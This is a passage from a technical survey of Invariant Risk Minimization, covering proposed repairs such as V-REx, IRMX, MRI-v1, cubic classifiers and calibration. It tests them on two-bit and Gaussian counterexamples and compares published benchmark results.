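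Lopez-Paz expects language models to offer a better setting, because a model's written reasoning can reveal which pattern it used, provided that reasoning is faithful. Lopez-Paz proposes asking a model the same question in several contexts, such as the perspectives of different medical specialists, and keeping what the answers have in common. The proposal is a sketch without experiments, and it drops IRM's optimization problem. Lopez-Paz also notes that changing the context cannot expose an error that runs through the model's entire training corpus. Finding such errors would require other models, retrieved documents or real-world experiments.

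## Repairs tested on the same examples

Better training cannot help when the exact solution is wrong, as it is for linear IRM at α = 0.1, so a repair has to change the optimization problem. The two-bit environments are small enough to check three such changes by hand: requiring equal risks in every environment, replacing IRM's constraint, and letting w range over more functions.

### Requiring equal risks

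Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)*, proposed a method called V-REx, which penalizes the variance of the training risks:

> minimize Σₑ Rₑ(f) + γ·Var(R₁(f), R₂(f), …) over f.

At γ = 0 this is ERM. As γ grows without limit, the risks must become equal. The idea is that a predictor whose risk is the same across the training environments should also be robust to larger changes of the same kind.

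In the α = 0.1 example, the risk of the bad solution f₊ depends on β, while that of a·X1 does not. For f = w₁·X1 + w₂·X2 the risk is

> ½(1 + w₁² + w₂² − 2a·w₁) − b·w₂(1 − a·w₁).

The risk is the same at two values of b only if w₂ = 0 or w₁ = 1/a. The bad solutions of linear IRM have w₁ = 1/(2a) and a non-zero w₂, so requiring equal risks excludes them. Predictors with w₁ = 1/a = 1.25 meet the requirement, but their risk is at least 0.281, which is higher than the risk of a·X1, so a·X1 is selected.

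More generally, the risk of any fixed function of the two bits is linear in β, so if it is equal at two values of β, it is equal at all of them, including β = ½. At that value X2 is a coin flip, so no predictor beats the best one based on X1. This argument holds for any loss, so requiring equal risks also repairs the earlier failures under logistic, 0-1, hinge and absolute loss, and the failure caused by a bound on a scalar w.

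In a new, unpublished calculation for the α = 0.1 example, the penalized version improves steadily with γ:

| γ | w₁ | w₂ | Test risk at β = 0.9 | ERM would learn it at β = |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.692 | 0.246 | 0.304 | 0.225 |
| 100 | 0.704 | 0.229 | 0.291 | 0.238 |
| 1,000 | 0.751 | 0.157 | 0.244 | 0.303 |
| 10,000 | 0.795 | 0.046 | 0.195 | 0.436 |
| no limit | 0.8 | 0 | 0.180 | 0.5 |

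Raising the penalty weight here moves the solution towards a predictor suited to environments where X2 is useless, whereas in IRMv1 it moved the solution towards one suited to environments where X2 is more reliable than in training.

The weights have to be large because the two training environments are similar. The difference between their risks is proportional to the gap between their values of β, and the penalty squares that difference, so halving the gap requires quadrupling γ for the same effect. Chen and colleagues saw this weakness in Colored-MNIST experiments, where the accuracy of V-REx fell more sharply than that of IRMv1 as the training environments became more alike.

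### Equal risks together with linear IRM

Chen and colleagues therefore added the V-REx penalty to the IRMv1 penalty and called the combination IRMX. The exact version requires both the linear condition and equal risks. Under square loss, the linear condition reduces the risk to ½(E[Y²] − E[f·Y]). If E[Y²] is the same in every environment, equal risks then force E[f·Y] to be the same too. In the two-bit environments, E[f·Y] = a·w₁ + b·w₂, so w₂ must be zero.

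Chen and colleagues proved that, for every α between 0 and 1 and under both square and logistic loss, the odd predictors that pass both conditions are exactly the ones that unrestricted IRM allows. Any two distinct values of β are enough. They note that there are more solutions if predictors need not be odd. For example, the predictor that outputs 0.8·X1 when X2 = +1 and 0 when X2 = −1 passes both conditions at every β, even though it uses X2. Under square loss, these extra solutions do no harm because they all have w₂ = 0 and w₁ below a, so their risk, ½(1 − a·w₁), is higher than that of a·X1. The example above has a risk of 0.34.

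Equal risks alone solve the two-bit problem, but the Gaussian example with two environments and one spurious feature gives a reason to add the linear condition. The stable feature C has mean Y, and the spurious feature S has mean 3Y in the first environment and 4Y, with twice the variance, in the second. For f = p·C + q·S under square loss, the two risks are equal if q = 0 or p = 1 − 4q. In a new, unpublished calculation, the best predictor with p = 1 − 4q is (C + 2S)/9. V-REx returns this predictor because its risk is 0.056 in both training environments, against 0.25 for the best predictor based on C. When S reverses to mean −3Y with variance 1, the predictor's risk is 1.24. Adding the linear condition excludes this predictor, because E[f·Y] is p + 3q in the first environment and p + 4q in the second.

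The theory behind V-REx also requires more than two environments. Krueger and colleagues proved that equalizing squared errors across environments recovers the causal coefficients of a linear model if the environments include three different interventions on each input. Two interventions are not enough because a wrong predictor leads to a quadratic equation, which can have two solutions. The theorem also assumes that the label is equally predictable at every input. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) considered the theoretical support for V-REx insufficient. In *Risk Variance Penalization*, they proposed a slightly different penalty and a method for choosing its weight.

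Chen and colleagues compared the methods on Colored-MNIST with the color reversed at test time. They trained IRMX both with fixed penalty weights and with their own optimizer, PAIR, which adjusts those weights during training.

| Method | Test accuracy, α = 0.25 | Test accuracy, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.1% | 73.3% |
| IRMv1 | 67.3% | 76.8% |
| V-REx | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| IRMX, fixed weights | 65.8% | 81.6% |
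| IRMX with PAIR | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| Limit for a predictor based on the digit | 75% | 90% |

V-REx accounts for most of the gain over IRMv1 at α = 0.1. Adding the IRMv1 penalty with fixed weights lowered accuracy, and PAIR's lead over V-REx is no larger than the spread between runs. Since every exact solution has 90% accuracy at α = 0.1, the table is only indirect evidence that the repair works as the algebra predicts.

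The gains are smaller on more realistic data. Krueger and colleagues found that V-REx was within one percentage point of ERM on all four datasets they tried from DomainBed, a standard suite for comparing such methods. Chen and colleagues report that IRMv1 beat ERM on one of six WILDS datasets, V-REx did so on two, and PAIR did so on four.

### Replacing the constraint

Huh and Baidya attribute the problem to how IRM enforces invariance. Under square loss, unrestricted IRM requires E[Y | f(X) = v] = v in each environment. It doesn't compare environments directly, so their conditional means agree only because each equals v. They point out that making m environments agree takes m − 1 equations, while IRM imposes m, and the extra one fixes the shared value.

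With a linear w, the average E[f²] replaces v and can differ between environments, so the environments no longer have to share a common value. Huh and Baidya call this the fundamental design flaw of IRM.

They also tested whether the surplus equation caused the failure. Requiring only that E[f²] − E[f·Y] be the same in every environment does not help. In the α = 0.1 example, this relaxed condition admits every odd predictor with w₁ = 0.625. The best of these is 0.625·X1 + 0.275·X2, which has a lower training risk than a·X1 and a test risk of 0.343.

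Their replacement, MRI (for "mirror reflected IRM"), swaps the roles of label and prediction. It requires the average output for each label, E[f(X) | Y = y], to agree across environments. The practical form, MRI-v1, requires only that

> E[f(X)·Y] be the same in every training environment.

For f₊ this quantity changes with β, so f₊ violates the constraint. In general the quantity is a·w₁ + b·w₂, so keeping it constant across two different values of b requires w₂ = 0. Among the predictors that satisfy the constraint, the invariant one has the lowest training risk under both square and logistic loss, even if f can be any function of the two bits. The constraint is also linear in f, so the problem has one minimum that gradient descent can reach from any starting point, whereas linear IRM leaves four isolated odd solutions.

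Huh and Baidya proved that, for linear predictors with d spurious features S, MRI-v1 gives every spurious feature a weight of zero if there are more than d training environments and their vectors E[S·Y] are in general position, meaning that they don't all lie in a common lower-dimensional plane. The stable features contribute the same amount to E[f·Y] in every environment, so the spurious contribution must be constant too. The spurious weights must therefore be orthogonal to every difference between the vectors E[S·Y]. With more than d environments, these differences span all d dimensions, so the weights must be zero.

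Unlike the earlier count for IRM, this result needs neither Gaussian features nor binary labels, and it has no exception for unequal variances. In the example with C and S, E[S·Y] is 3 in one environment and 4 in the other, so two environments are enough.

Huh and Baidya tested MRI-v1 on Colored-MNIST and on a new dataset that extends their problem of directions on a circle. Each image in the new dataset combines a coarse and a fine wave pattern, and only the direction of the coarse one has a stable relation to the label. Simple penalties with a large weight made IRMv1 output zero for every input, so the table shows results from an augmented Lagrangian, which enforces constraints without very large weights. The reference method is ERM on data where the spurious feature carries no information. Each cell shows test risk, with accuracy in brackets for classification.

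| Method | Waves, regression | Waves, classification | Colored-MNIST, α = 0.25 | Colored-MNIST, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.37 | 1.16 (50%) | 1.44 (10%) | 0.73 (80%) |
| IRMv1 | 0.62 | 0.51 (77%) | 0.69 (66%) | 0.47 (91%) |
| MRI-v1 | 0.46 | 0.47 (86%) | 0.64 (65%) | 0.29 (90%) |
| Reference | 0.46 | 0.47 (86%) | 0.58 (74%) | 0.24 (94%) |

At α = 0.1 the result matches the theory. IRMv1 and MRI-v1 have nearly the same accuracy, but IRMv1 has a much higher risk. (The reference method does better than α = 0.1 should allow, which is 90% accuracy and a risk of 0.325, so the labels may have been less noisy than stated.)

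The advantage disappeared on photographs. MRI-v1 had 71% test accuracy on VLCS, compared with 75% for ERM, and 36% on wildlife-camera images, compared with 39% for ERM. Huh and Baidya attribute this to environments whose images barely overlap.

### Giving the classifier a cubic term

The bad solution f₊ remains a solution because a linear w can only rescale it. Suppose w also has a cubic term, so that w(z) = u·z + v·z³.

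Let φ be odd, with value s when both bits are +1 and t when X1 = +1 and X2 = −1, and let f = w∘φ take the values p and q at those inputs. Write m₁ and m₂ for the mean labels there. Under square loss, w is optimal in an environment exactly when

> A·s + B·t = 0 and A·s³ + B·t³ = 0,
>
> where A = P(X1 = X2)·(p − m₁) and B = P(X1 ≠ X2)·(q − m₂).

If s and t are non-zero and differ in size, the only solution is A = B = 0. Then p must equal m₁ in every environment, which is impossible because m₁ changes with β. The remaining cases are quick to check:

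- If s = t, φ is a multiple of X1 and f is a·X1, or 0 if both are zero.
- If s = −t, φ is a multiple of X2, whose relation to the label changes.
- If only one of s and t is zero, the output at the other input must again equal a mean that changes.

Adding one cubic term excludes f₊ and f₋. Among odd representations, it leaves exactly the predictors that unrestricted IRM allows. At f₊, the derivative of the risk with respect to the cubic coefficient is 0.0057 for β = 0.2 and 0.0150 for β = 0.25, so a small negative cubic term would lower the risk in both environments.

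Odd representations are a special case, and the cubic term does not help with every other representation. Let φ equal X1 when X2 = +1 and 0 when X2 = −1. Since z³ = z at each of its values (−1, 0 and +1), the cubic term adds nothing and 0.8·φ still passes. This is the harmless predictor from the discussion of IRMX, but it shows that φ can be chosen to exploit the limits of a restricted classifier. Adding a constant and a squared term to w rules out this predictor. w is then a full cubic polynomial, which can take any values at four points, and two bits have only four possible inputs, so w is effectively unrestricted.

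Huh and Baidya argue that other restricted classes are vulnerable in the same way as the linear one. If w is a combination of fixed functions ψ₁, ψ₂ and so on, the constraint under square loss becomes

> E[ψₖ(f)·Y] = E[ψₖ(f)·f] for each k,

and the right-hand side still depends on the environment. They conclude that no meaningful invariance survives once w is restricted. That is too strong, since a full cubic restores it on two bits. Their argument shows that a restricted class comes with no general guarantee, and they do not prove that every such class admits a bad solution, or that IRM would select it.

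The cubic remedy does not scale well either. An input with n possible values may need a polynomial of degree n − 1, and images have far too many values for that. Kamath and colleagues also concluded that IRM needs practical methods with a non-linear w. But a very flexible w brings back the problem that inputs in finite samples rarely coincide.

### Failures that none of the repairs fix

When an input T identifies the environment, a predictor can treat each environment separately. V-REx then keeps the best predictor for the environment with β = 0.2, which has a risk of 0.264, and worsens the predictor for the other environment until its risk is also 0.264. MRI-v1 shrinks the outputs in one environment and enlarges them in the other until E[f·Y] matches. Both methods still produce predictors that rely on X2. Enlarging the classifier class does not help, because IRM fails here even with an unrestricted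 classifier.

The repairs also allow the spurious combination t in the Gaussian environments with means (3, 1) and (1, 3), because t has the same joint distribution with the label in both.

### Two invariant predictors, and then only one

Equal risks and equal E[f·Y] do something that unrestricted IRM does not: they look at how well a feature predicts the label overall. For a predictor that outputs the correct mean label given φ(X), square loss gives

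> E[f·Y] = E[f²] and risk = ½(E[Y²] − E[f²]).

If E[Y²] is fixed, both conditions require E[f²] to be the same in every environment. Chen and colleagues assume this when they prove that predictors allowed by unrestricted IRM have equal risks. For square loss, their proof requires φ(X) to have the same distribution in every environment.

In the example with two separately invariant features, this requirement selects the better one. The risk of 0.3·X2 changes with θ but the risk of 0.3·X1 does not, so adding either condition to unrestricted IRM leaves 0.3·X1 as the solution.

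The conditions select a different predictor when they are used alone over all functions of the two inputs. The following figures come from a new, unpublished calculation with training θ values of −0.1 and −0.05.

| Method | Average training risk | Risk as θ approaches 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.432 | 0.471 |
| Unrestricted IRM: 0.3·X2 | 0.463 | 0.500 |
| Unrestricted IRM plus either condition: 0.3·X1 | 0.470 | 0.470 |
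| Equal risks alone | 0.443 | 0.470 |
| Equal E[f·Y] alone | 0.442 | 0.490 |

The last two predictors combine both features, although the combination is not invariant in IRM's sense. The equal-risk predictor has the same worst-case risk as the predictor 0.3·X1 and a lower training risk.

Now delete X1, which leaves 0.3·X2 as the best predictor in every environment. For f = k·X2 the risk is

> ½[1 + (k² − 0.6k)(⅔ − 2θ)],

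which is the same at two values of θ only if k is 0 or 0.6. Both give a risk of 0.5, and no other function of X2 with equal risks does better, so V-REx gains nothing over the constant 0. MRI-v1 requires 0.3k(⅔ − 2θ) to be constant, so k = 0. Both methods reject the only useful feature. Its relation to the label is perfectly stable, but the share of missing readings is not.

### When the noise differs

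Equal risks do worse still if labels are noisier in some environments. In the Gaussian example of Arjovsky and colleagues, where X2 is Y plus a little noise, the variance σ² of both X1 and the label noise is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The stable predictor f = X1 has a risk of 5 in one environment and 10 in the other, so it fails. For f = w₁·X1 + w₂·X2 the risk is

> ½[σ²·((w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + (w₂ − 1)²) + w₂²].

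A linear predictor w₁X1 + w₂X2 has the same risk at both values of σ² only if w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1. Exact V-REx restricted to linear predictors therefore returns the spurious feature X2, with a risk of 0.5. If X2 became −Y plus noise in a new environment with σ² = 10, the same predictor would have a risk of 40.5.

Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that V-REx cannot distinguish a poorly fitted environment from one that is inherently hard to predict. On their linear Gaussian tasks, IRM succeeded and V-REx performed poorly when the label noise varied.

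MRI-v1 fails differently in this example. Here E[f·Y] = σ²(w₁ + 2w₂), which stays constant as σ² changes only if w₁ = −2w₂. Any such combination is uncorrelated with Y, so MRI-v1 returns the constant 0. This happens because the spread of X1 changes along with the noise. If only the noise changed, E[X1·Y] would stay constant and MRI-v1 would return X1, while V-REx would still return X2.

### When the label frequencies shift

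Label frequencies can change in two ways, which affect the methods differently. Suppose X1 is a bit that matches the label 90% of the time.

In the first case, the share of examples with X1 = +1 rises from 50% to 80%, which makes positive labels more common. The mean label given X1 is still 0.8·X1, so unrestricted IRM accepts X1. The risk stays at 0.18, so V-REx accepts it too. The full MRI condition rejects X1 because the average output for positive labels rises from 0.64 to 0.76. Huh and Baidya state that MRI requires both the label frequencies and the distribution of the stable features to be constant.

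Whether X1 passes MRI-v1 depends on how the labels are coded, which is arbitrary. With labels coded −1 and +1, E[f·Y] is 0.64 in both environments, so X1 passes. With labels coded 0 and 1, the correct predictor outputs 0.1 or 0.9, and E[f·Y] is 0.41 in one environment and 0.65 in the other, so X1 fails.

In the second case, the share of positive labels rises from 50% to 80%, and X1 still copies each label with a 10% error rate. The mean label at X1 = +1 rises from 0.8 to 0.95, so unrestricted IRM rejects X1. But a multiple of X1 keeps the same risk and the same average output for each label, so V-REx and the full MRI condition both accept it.

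Krueger and colleagues tested something close to the first case, a version of Colored-MNIST in which the share of digits 0–4 differed between environments. V-REx was more accurate than IRMv1 at every level of imbalance. Under strong imbalance, however, none of 340 random hyperparameter settings brought IRMv1 above 50% test accuracy, and only 4.4% did so for V-REx.

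## What simultaneous optimality defines

The table below compares the counterexamples that use unlimited data. Its last column shows whether the predictor that exact IRM returns is invariant in conditional mean, meaning that the mean label for a given prediction is the same in every environment.

| Case | Classifier w | Loss | Do more environments help? | Same mean label for a given prediction? |
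|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two bits, α = 0.1 | linear | square (similar with logistic) | only by moving the average β towards ½ | no, not even in training |
| Two bits, loss changed | any function | 0-1, hinge, absolute | only if some have β above ½, and not always then | no, not even in training |
| Two bits, scalar w bounded | linear, bounded | square | only if the average β is exactly ½ | no, not even in training |
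| Stable bit always right | any function | logistic | no | yes, but the prediction is a useless constant |
| Input reveals the environment | any function | square, logistic | not if the input identifies each one | in training only |
| Fewer environments than spurious dimensions | any function, linear φ | square, logistic | yes, if they differ in enough directions | in training only |
| Non-linear φ, continuous spurious feature | any function | square, logistic | no finite number, with rare exceptions | in training only |
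| Stable bit changes outside the training range | any function | square, logistic | not if they stay in that range | in training only |
| Two separately invariant features | any function | square, logistic | only if they raise the average θ above 0 | yes |

In the first three cases, the training data contain evidence against the chosen predictor. Under 0-1 loss, for example, IRM returns X2 although the mean label at X2 = +1 is 0.8 in one training environment and 0.6 in the other. When the stable bit is always right, IRM wrongly rejects X1, whose relation to the label never changes. In the last five cases, the chosen predictor has equal conditional means across the training environments, so any method that requires only equal conditional means would also accept it.

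### From strong to weak invariance

The table orders the five notions of invariance in these cases from strongest to weakest. Each example satisfies the notion in its row but not the one above it.

| Notion | Requirement across training environments | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Joint distribution | φ(X) and Y have the same joint distribution | – |
| Conditional distribution | Y has the same distribution given φ(X) | X2 as a sensor whose share of missing readings varies |
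| Conditional mean | Y has the same mean given φ(X) | X1 with Gaussian noise of variance 10 or 20 |
| Optimality in a restricted class | no classifier in the class improves the prediction | 0.8·X1 if X2 = +1, otherwise 0; classifiers u·z + v·z³ |
| No gain from rescaling | no multiple of the prediction has lower risk | f₊ = 0.625·X1 + 0.331·X2 |

The last two examples come from the two-bit environments with α = 0.1. Adding a linear or cubic term cannot improve the predictor that outputs 0 whenever X2 = −1. But the mean label when X2 = −1 is −0.6 in one training environment and −0.5 in the other, so this predictor fails the conditional-mean test. Rescaling the predictor f₊ cannot lower its risk in either environment, but a small cubic correction would lower it in both.

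For binary labels, equal conditional means and equal conditional distributions are the same requirement. The lower part of the ranking depends on the class of classifiers. Equal conditional means imply optimality in a restricted class if the class includes the identity function. The proof by Kamath and colleagues shows that optimality rules out any gain from rescaling if the class contains every multiple of its members. Bounding w violates this second condition, so IRM with a bounded w accepts underconfident predictors that linear IRM rejects.

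Under square loss, a single formula covers the three weakest notions:

> E[(f(X) − Y)·h(f(X))] = 0 in every training environment, for every adjustment h that the classifier can make.

Huh and Baidya derive simultaneous optimality by requiring that the risk in each environment stay the same, to first order, when the prediction f shifts by a small multiple of h(f). If h can be any function, the condition is E[Y | f(X) = v] = v for each output v, so the conditional means agree across environments. If h(z) can only be z or z³, the condition is optimality among linear and cubic corrections, and if it can only be z, the condition is that of linear IRM. Simultaneous optimality therefore means that none of the available adjustments can correct the predictor's errors in any environment. It guarantees equal conditional means only if there are enough adjustments to detect every difference between them.

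Equal risks across environments, the requirement behind V-REx, do not fit into this order. Equal joint distributions imply equal risks, but equal conditional distributions do not, because the sensor's risk rises as more readings go missing. Equal risks also do not imply any of the weaker notions. In the two-bit environments, 2·X1 has the same risk everywhere, but scaling it down would lower that risk.

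### Calibration in every environment

A classifier is calibrated if events to which it assigns a probability of 0.9 happen 90% of the time. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, connected this property with IRM. They call a classifier calibrated on the training environments if

> E[Y | f(X) = t] = t for every output t, in each environment separately,

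with labels coded 0 and 1. Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 0.9 probability of illness, but 85% of them are ill in one hospital and 95% in another. The model may then be relying on something specific to each hospital.

Any classifier that satisfies this condition has equal conditional means across environments. Conversely, if the conditional means agree, replacing each output with the shared mean produces a calibrated classifier with no higher squared error. With unrestricted w and square loss, IRM therefore allows exactly the predictors that are calibrated in every training environment, and it returns the one with the lowest training risk.

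Linear IRM checks much less. Write c(t) = t − E[Y | f(X) = t] for the calibration error at output t. Calibration requires c(t) = 0 at every output, whereas linear IRM requires only

> E[f(X)·c(f(X))] = 0,

a single average of the errors, weighted by the output. The opposite errors of f₊ cancel in this average.

A new, unpublished calculation for the α = 0.1 example compares the average size of the calibration error with the risk.

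| Predictor | Average calibration error in training | Average training risk | Test risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8·X1 | 0 points | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| ERM | 1.1 points | 0.156 | 0.304 |
| f₊ | 2.8 points | 0.159 | 0.382 |

The calibration error ranks the three predictors in the same order as the test risk, and computing it requires no test data. But a low calibration error is not enough to choose a predictor, because the constant 0 is also perfectly calibrated. Wald and colleagues suggest choosing the model with the lowest average calibration error among those whose validation accuracy exceeds a threshold. This rule would select 0.8·X1 here because all three predictors are 90% accurate. But at α = 0.25, with training β of 0.1 and 0.2, the invariant predictor is 75% accurate in training and ERM is 85% accurate. A threshold of 80% would then exclude the invariant predictor.

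### What calibration guarantees

The main theorem of Wald and colleagues concerns a binary label and Gaussian features, d of which are spurious, with means and covariances that vary between environments. A linear classifier followed by an invertible function, such as the sigmoid, gives every spurious feature zero weight if it is calibrated in more than 2d training environments in general position. Almost every choice of environments meets this last condition. The proof first shows that, under calibration, the ratio of the score's mean to its variance, given the label, is the same in every environment. It then shows that no classifier that gives a spurious feature nonzero weight can satisfy so many of these equations.

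A second theorem covers regression where the label Y is a linear function of its causes plus noise. With slightly more environments than features, a linear predictor calibrated for both the mean and the spread of Y must use the true causal coefficients and ignore the spurious features.

The classification result holds with fewer environments, d + 2, if the spurious features are independent and have equal variance within each environment. Wald and colleagues say this is one more than IRM needs, because minimizing risk removes a further degree of freedom. The earlier example with φ(X) = 2C + S contradicts their claim, because minimizing risk there favors the spurious solution, and exact IRM fails with d + 1 environments.

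The theorems assume linear predictors and unlimited data, and Wald and colleagues regard them more as motivation than as a full justification for their methods. For non-linear predictors, calibration is the same condition as unrestricted IRM, so it has the same weaknesses. It allows the predictor that identifies its environment from the input, the non-linear function g(S) that matches the label equally often in two environments, and 0.3·X2 in the example with two invariant features.

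### Training for calibration

Wald and colleagues train for calibration by adding a penalty to the ordinary loss. The penalty multiplies the calibration errors of each pair of examples from the same environment and weights the product by how similar the model's confidence is on the two examples. Errors in the same direction at similar confidence levels therefore add up, while errors at distant levels barely cancel. In effect, the penalty tests a very large set of adjustments h, whereas linear IRM tests one.

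The penalty compares accuracy with confidence, the probability assigned to the predicted label, so it treats outputs of 0.1 and 0.9 alike. Suppose a model outputs these two values equally often, and the true frequencies of the positive label are 0.15 and 0.95. Its accuracy is 85% on one group and 95% on the other, or 90% overall, which matches its confidence. The penalty is therefore zero even though both probabilities are wrong. This problem does not affect odd predictors in the two-bit environments, where the errors at the two outputs mirror each other. In the earlier logistic-loss example with α = 0.05, Wald and colleagues found that, among odd predictors, only the invariant predictor and the constant had zero penalty.

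They also trained 300 networks on Colored-MNIST, a third each with ERM, IRM and their own penalty. The average calibration error on validation data from the training environments had a correlation of −0.92 with test accuracy, compared with −0.59 for the IRMv1 penalty.

Their main experiment used real data from the WILDS benchmark. FMoW contains satellite images from different regions, and Camelyon17 contains tissue images from different hospitals. They started from models trained with ERM, IRM or DeepCORAL, which aligns feature statistics across environments, and tried three remedies. Pooled recalibration adjusts the outputs using validation data from all environments together. Robust recalibration adjusts them to minimize the squared error in the worst environment. The third remedy retrains the top layers with the calibration penalty. The table gives test accuracy, measured for FMoW in the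 worst unseen region.

| Data and starting model | Original | Pooled recalibration | Robust recalibration | Calibration penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW, ERM | 32.6% | 33.1% | 37.2% | 44.2% |
| FMoW, DeepCORAL | 31.7% | 31.8% | 33.9% | 40.1% |
| FMoW, IRM | 31.3% | 31.8% | 34.4% | 42.2% |
| Camelyon17, ERM | 66.7% | 71.2% | 71.2% | 75.8% |
| Camelyon17, DeepCORAL | 72.4% | 76.0% | 76.8% | 80.0% |
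| Camelyon17, IRM | 70.9% | 73.3% | 73.4% | 74.0% |

On FMoW, the gains from the penalty are several times the variation between runs, and robust recalibration beats pooled recalibration, so keeping the environments separate seems to matter. On Camelyon17, the two kinds of recalibration give nearly the same accuracy, so calibration itself may account for much of the improvement. IRM's gain of 3 points there is smaller than its standard deviation over four runs.

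Robust recalibration does not necessarily calibrate a model in every environment. In the α = 0.1 example, a new, unpublished calculation shows that recalibration would turn the ERM predictor into the best predictor for the harder environment, β = 0.25. That predictor still uses X2, and its test risk is 0.280.

### Is the linear form at fault, or the definition?

One reading of the counterexamples is that the idea behind IRM is sound but its linear form fails. Kamath and colleagues attribute the failure at α = 0.1 to the gap between linear and unrestricted IRM, because unrestricted IRM finds the invariant predictor from the same two environments.

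The best argument for this reading is that whenever unrestricted IRM fails under square loss, the chosen predictor has equal conditional means in all the training environments. A method that compared those means directly, without reference to an optimal classifier, would be left with the same candidates. These failures are therefore evidence about the training environments or about choosing by training risk, and they do not show that optimality is a bad way to define invariance.

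Huh and Baidya argue instead that optimality is the wrong starting point. They object that IRM makes environments agree only indirectly, through a shared value. They call this "a single point of failure" because a linear classifier lets that value vary between environments.

In the two-bit data with α = 0.25 and training β of 0.1 and 0.2, the representation X2 is not invariant under square loss with unrestricted w. However, X2 is invariant under 0-1 loss, and 0.6·X2 is invariant under square loss when w is restricted to between −1 and 1. If instead X1 always equals the label, it is invariant under square loss but not under logistic loss. Changing the loss does not change the relation between the features and the label, so whether a representation is invariant depends on the loss and the class of classifiers as well as the data. Training a model also requires a restricted class, so in practice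 invariance may not be equivalent to having the same conditional means across environments.

The alternative is to state the requirement directly as a property of the distributions. Toyota and Fukumizu do this in their theorem and note that their definition differs from the original, which is based on optimal classifiers. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) measures violations with HSIC, a statistic for the dependence between variables, instead of comparing classifiers.

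A direct definition still requires choosing whether the mean, a quantile or the whole distribution should agree across environments. Requiring the whole distribution to agree would reject the right predictor in the Gaussian example. Choosing a loss function involves the same decision, because the loss determines which property is compared. Estimating dependence from a finite sample also requires a kernel or some other set of functions, which plays much the same role as the class of classifiers. But suitable kernels can detect any dependence given enough data, while a linear classifier misses some differences however much data there is.

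For square loss and unrestricted w, the two readings describe the same set of predictors, so no counterexample in that setting can decide between them. They differ when the loss or the class of w changes, and there the evidence favors the second reading, that optimality is a test for equal conditional means and is reliable only with a suitable loss and a rich enough class. However, defining invariance directly as equal conditional means would not solve the problems of uninformative environments or of choosing among invariant predictors.

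### Recent statements of the principle

Lopez-Paz summarizes the principle as framing a question "so its answer matches across situations". The formal version requires the label to be independent of the environment given φ(X). It places no restriction on w, so the α = 0.1 example does not contradict it. But if the features determine the label with certainty, IRM reduces to this condition only under the ε-optimal definition.

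The principle also does not specify which situations count. Lopez-Paz discusses this at length, quoting the philosopher James Woodward's view that a claim of invariance is incomplete until one specifies the changes under which the relation is invariant. The example with two separately invariant features shows that even a full specification may leave two answers that match across all situations.

*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* proves that the global minimum of its objective is invariant and achieves the lowest possible risk. The proof assumes that the invariant representation is sufficient, so switching to it never worsens prediction. This assumption does not hold in the two-bit example. At α = 0.1, switching from both bits to X1 alone raises the risk from at most 0.161 to 0.180 in each training environment. A model that balances prediction against a penalty could therefore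 keep some weight on X2.

Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, describes w as a linear classifier and makes the broader claim that any solution of the IRM problem recovers the causal features of the label. The proposition assumes that a structural causal model generates the data and that the training environments are diverse enough to "span the do-distribution", meaning the distribution under outside interventions.

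The two-bit example satisfies the first assumption. One can draw X1 as a fair coin, flip it with probability α to get Y, and flip Y with probability β to get X2. This gives the same distribution as before. In this construction, X1 causes Y, and only the last step varies between environments.

Fokoué gives no formula for the second assumption, and whether it excludes the example depends on how we read it. If the training environments only have to span the possible values of β, any two are enough, because the probabilities are linear in β. The predictor f₊ then passes at every β, and the proposition is false.

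For this assumption, Fokoué cites Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, whose set contains every distribution that keeps the relation between X1 and the label. A new, unpublished calculation shows that the assumption does exclude the failure if the training environments have to span that larger set. For two bits, six suitably chosen environments span it. The linear condition is an average over the distribution, so a predictor that satisfies it in those six environments satisfies it in the whole set. In the set's environments where X1 is always +1 and X2 is constant, the condition forces each output at X1 = +1 to be 0 or 0.8. In the one where X1 is always +1 and X2 equals Y, it forces the two outputs to be the same. The same argument applies to X1 = −1, so every predictor that satisfies the condition ignores X2, and linear IRM returns 0.8·X1.

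The proposition's proof consists of citations, including one to a theorem about linear predictors by Arjovsky and colleagues. That theorem assumes independent additive noise, which rules out the two-bit example, but the proposition omits this assumption.

Under the weaker meaning of diversity, the proposition would still fail if any classifier were allowed. In the example with two separately invariant features, X1 can again be treated as the cause of Y, with only the mechanism behind X2 varying. Almost any two environments identify every invariant predictor in that family. If θ is negative in both, unrestricted IRM returns 0.3·X2, which ignores X1, the cause of Y.
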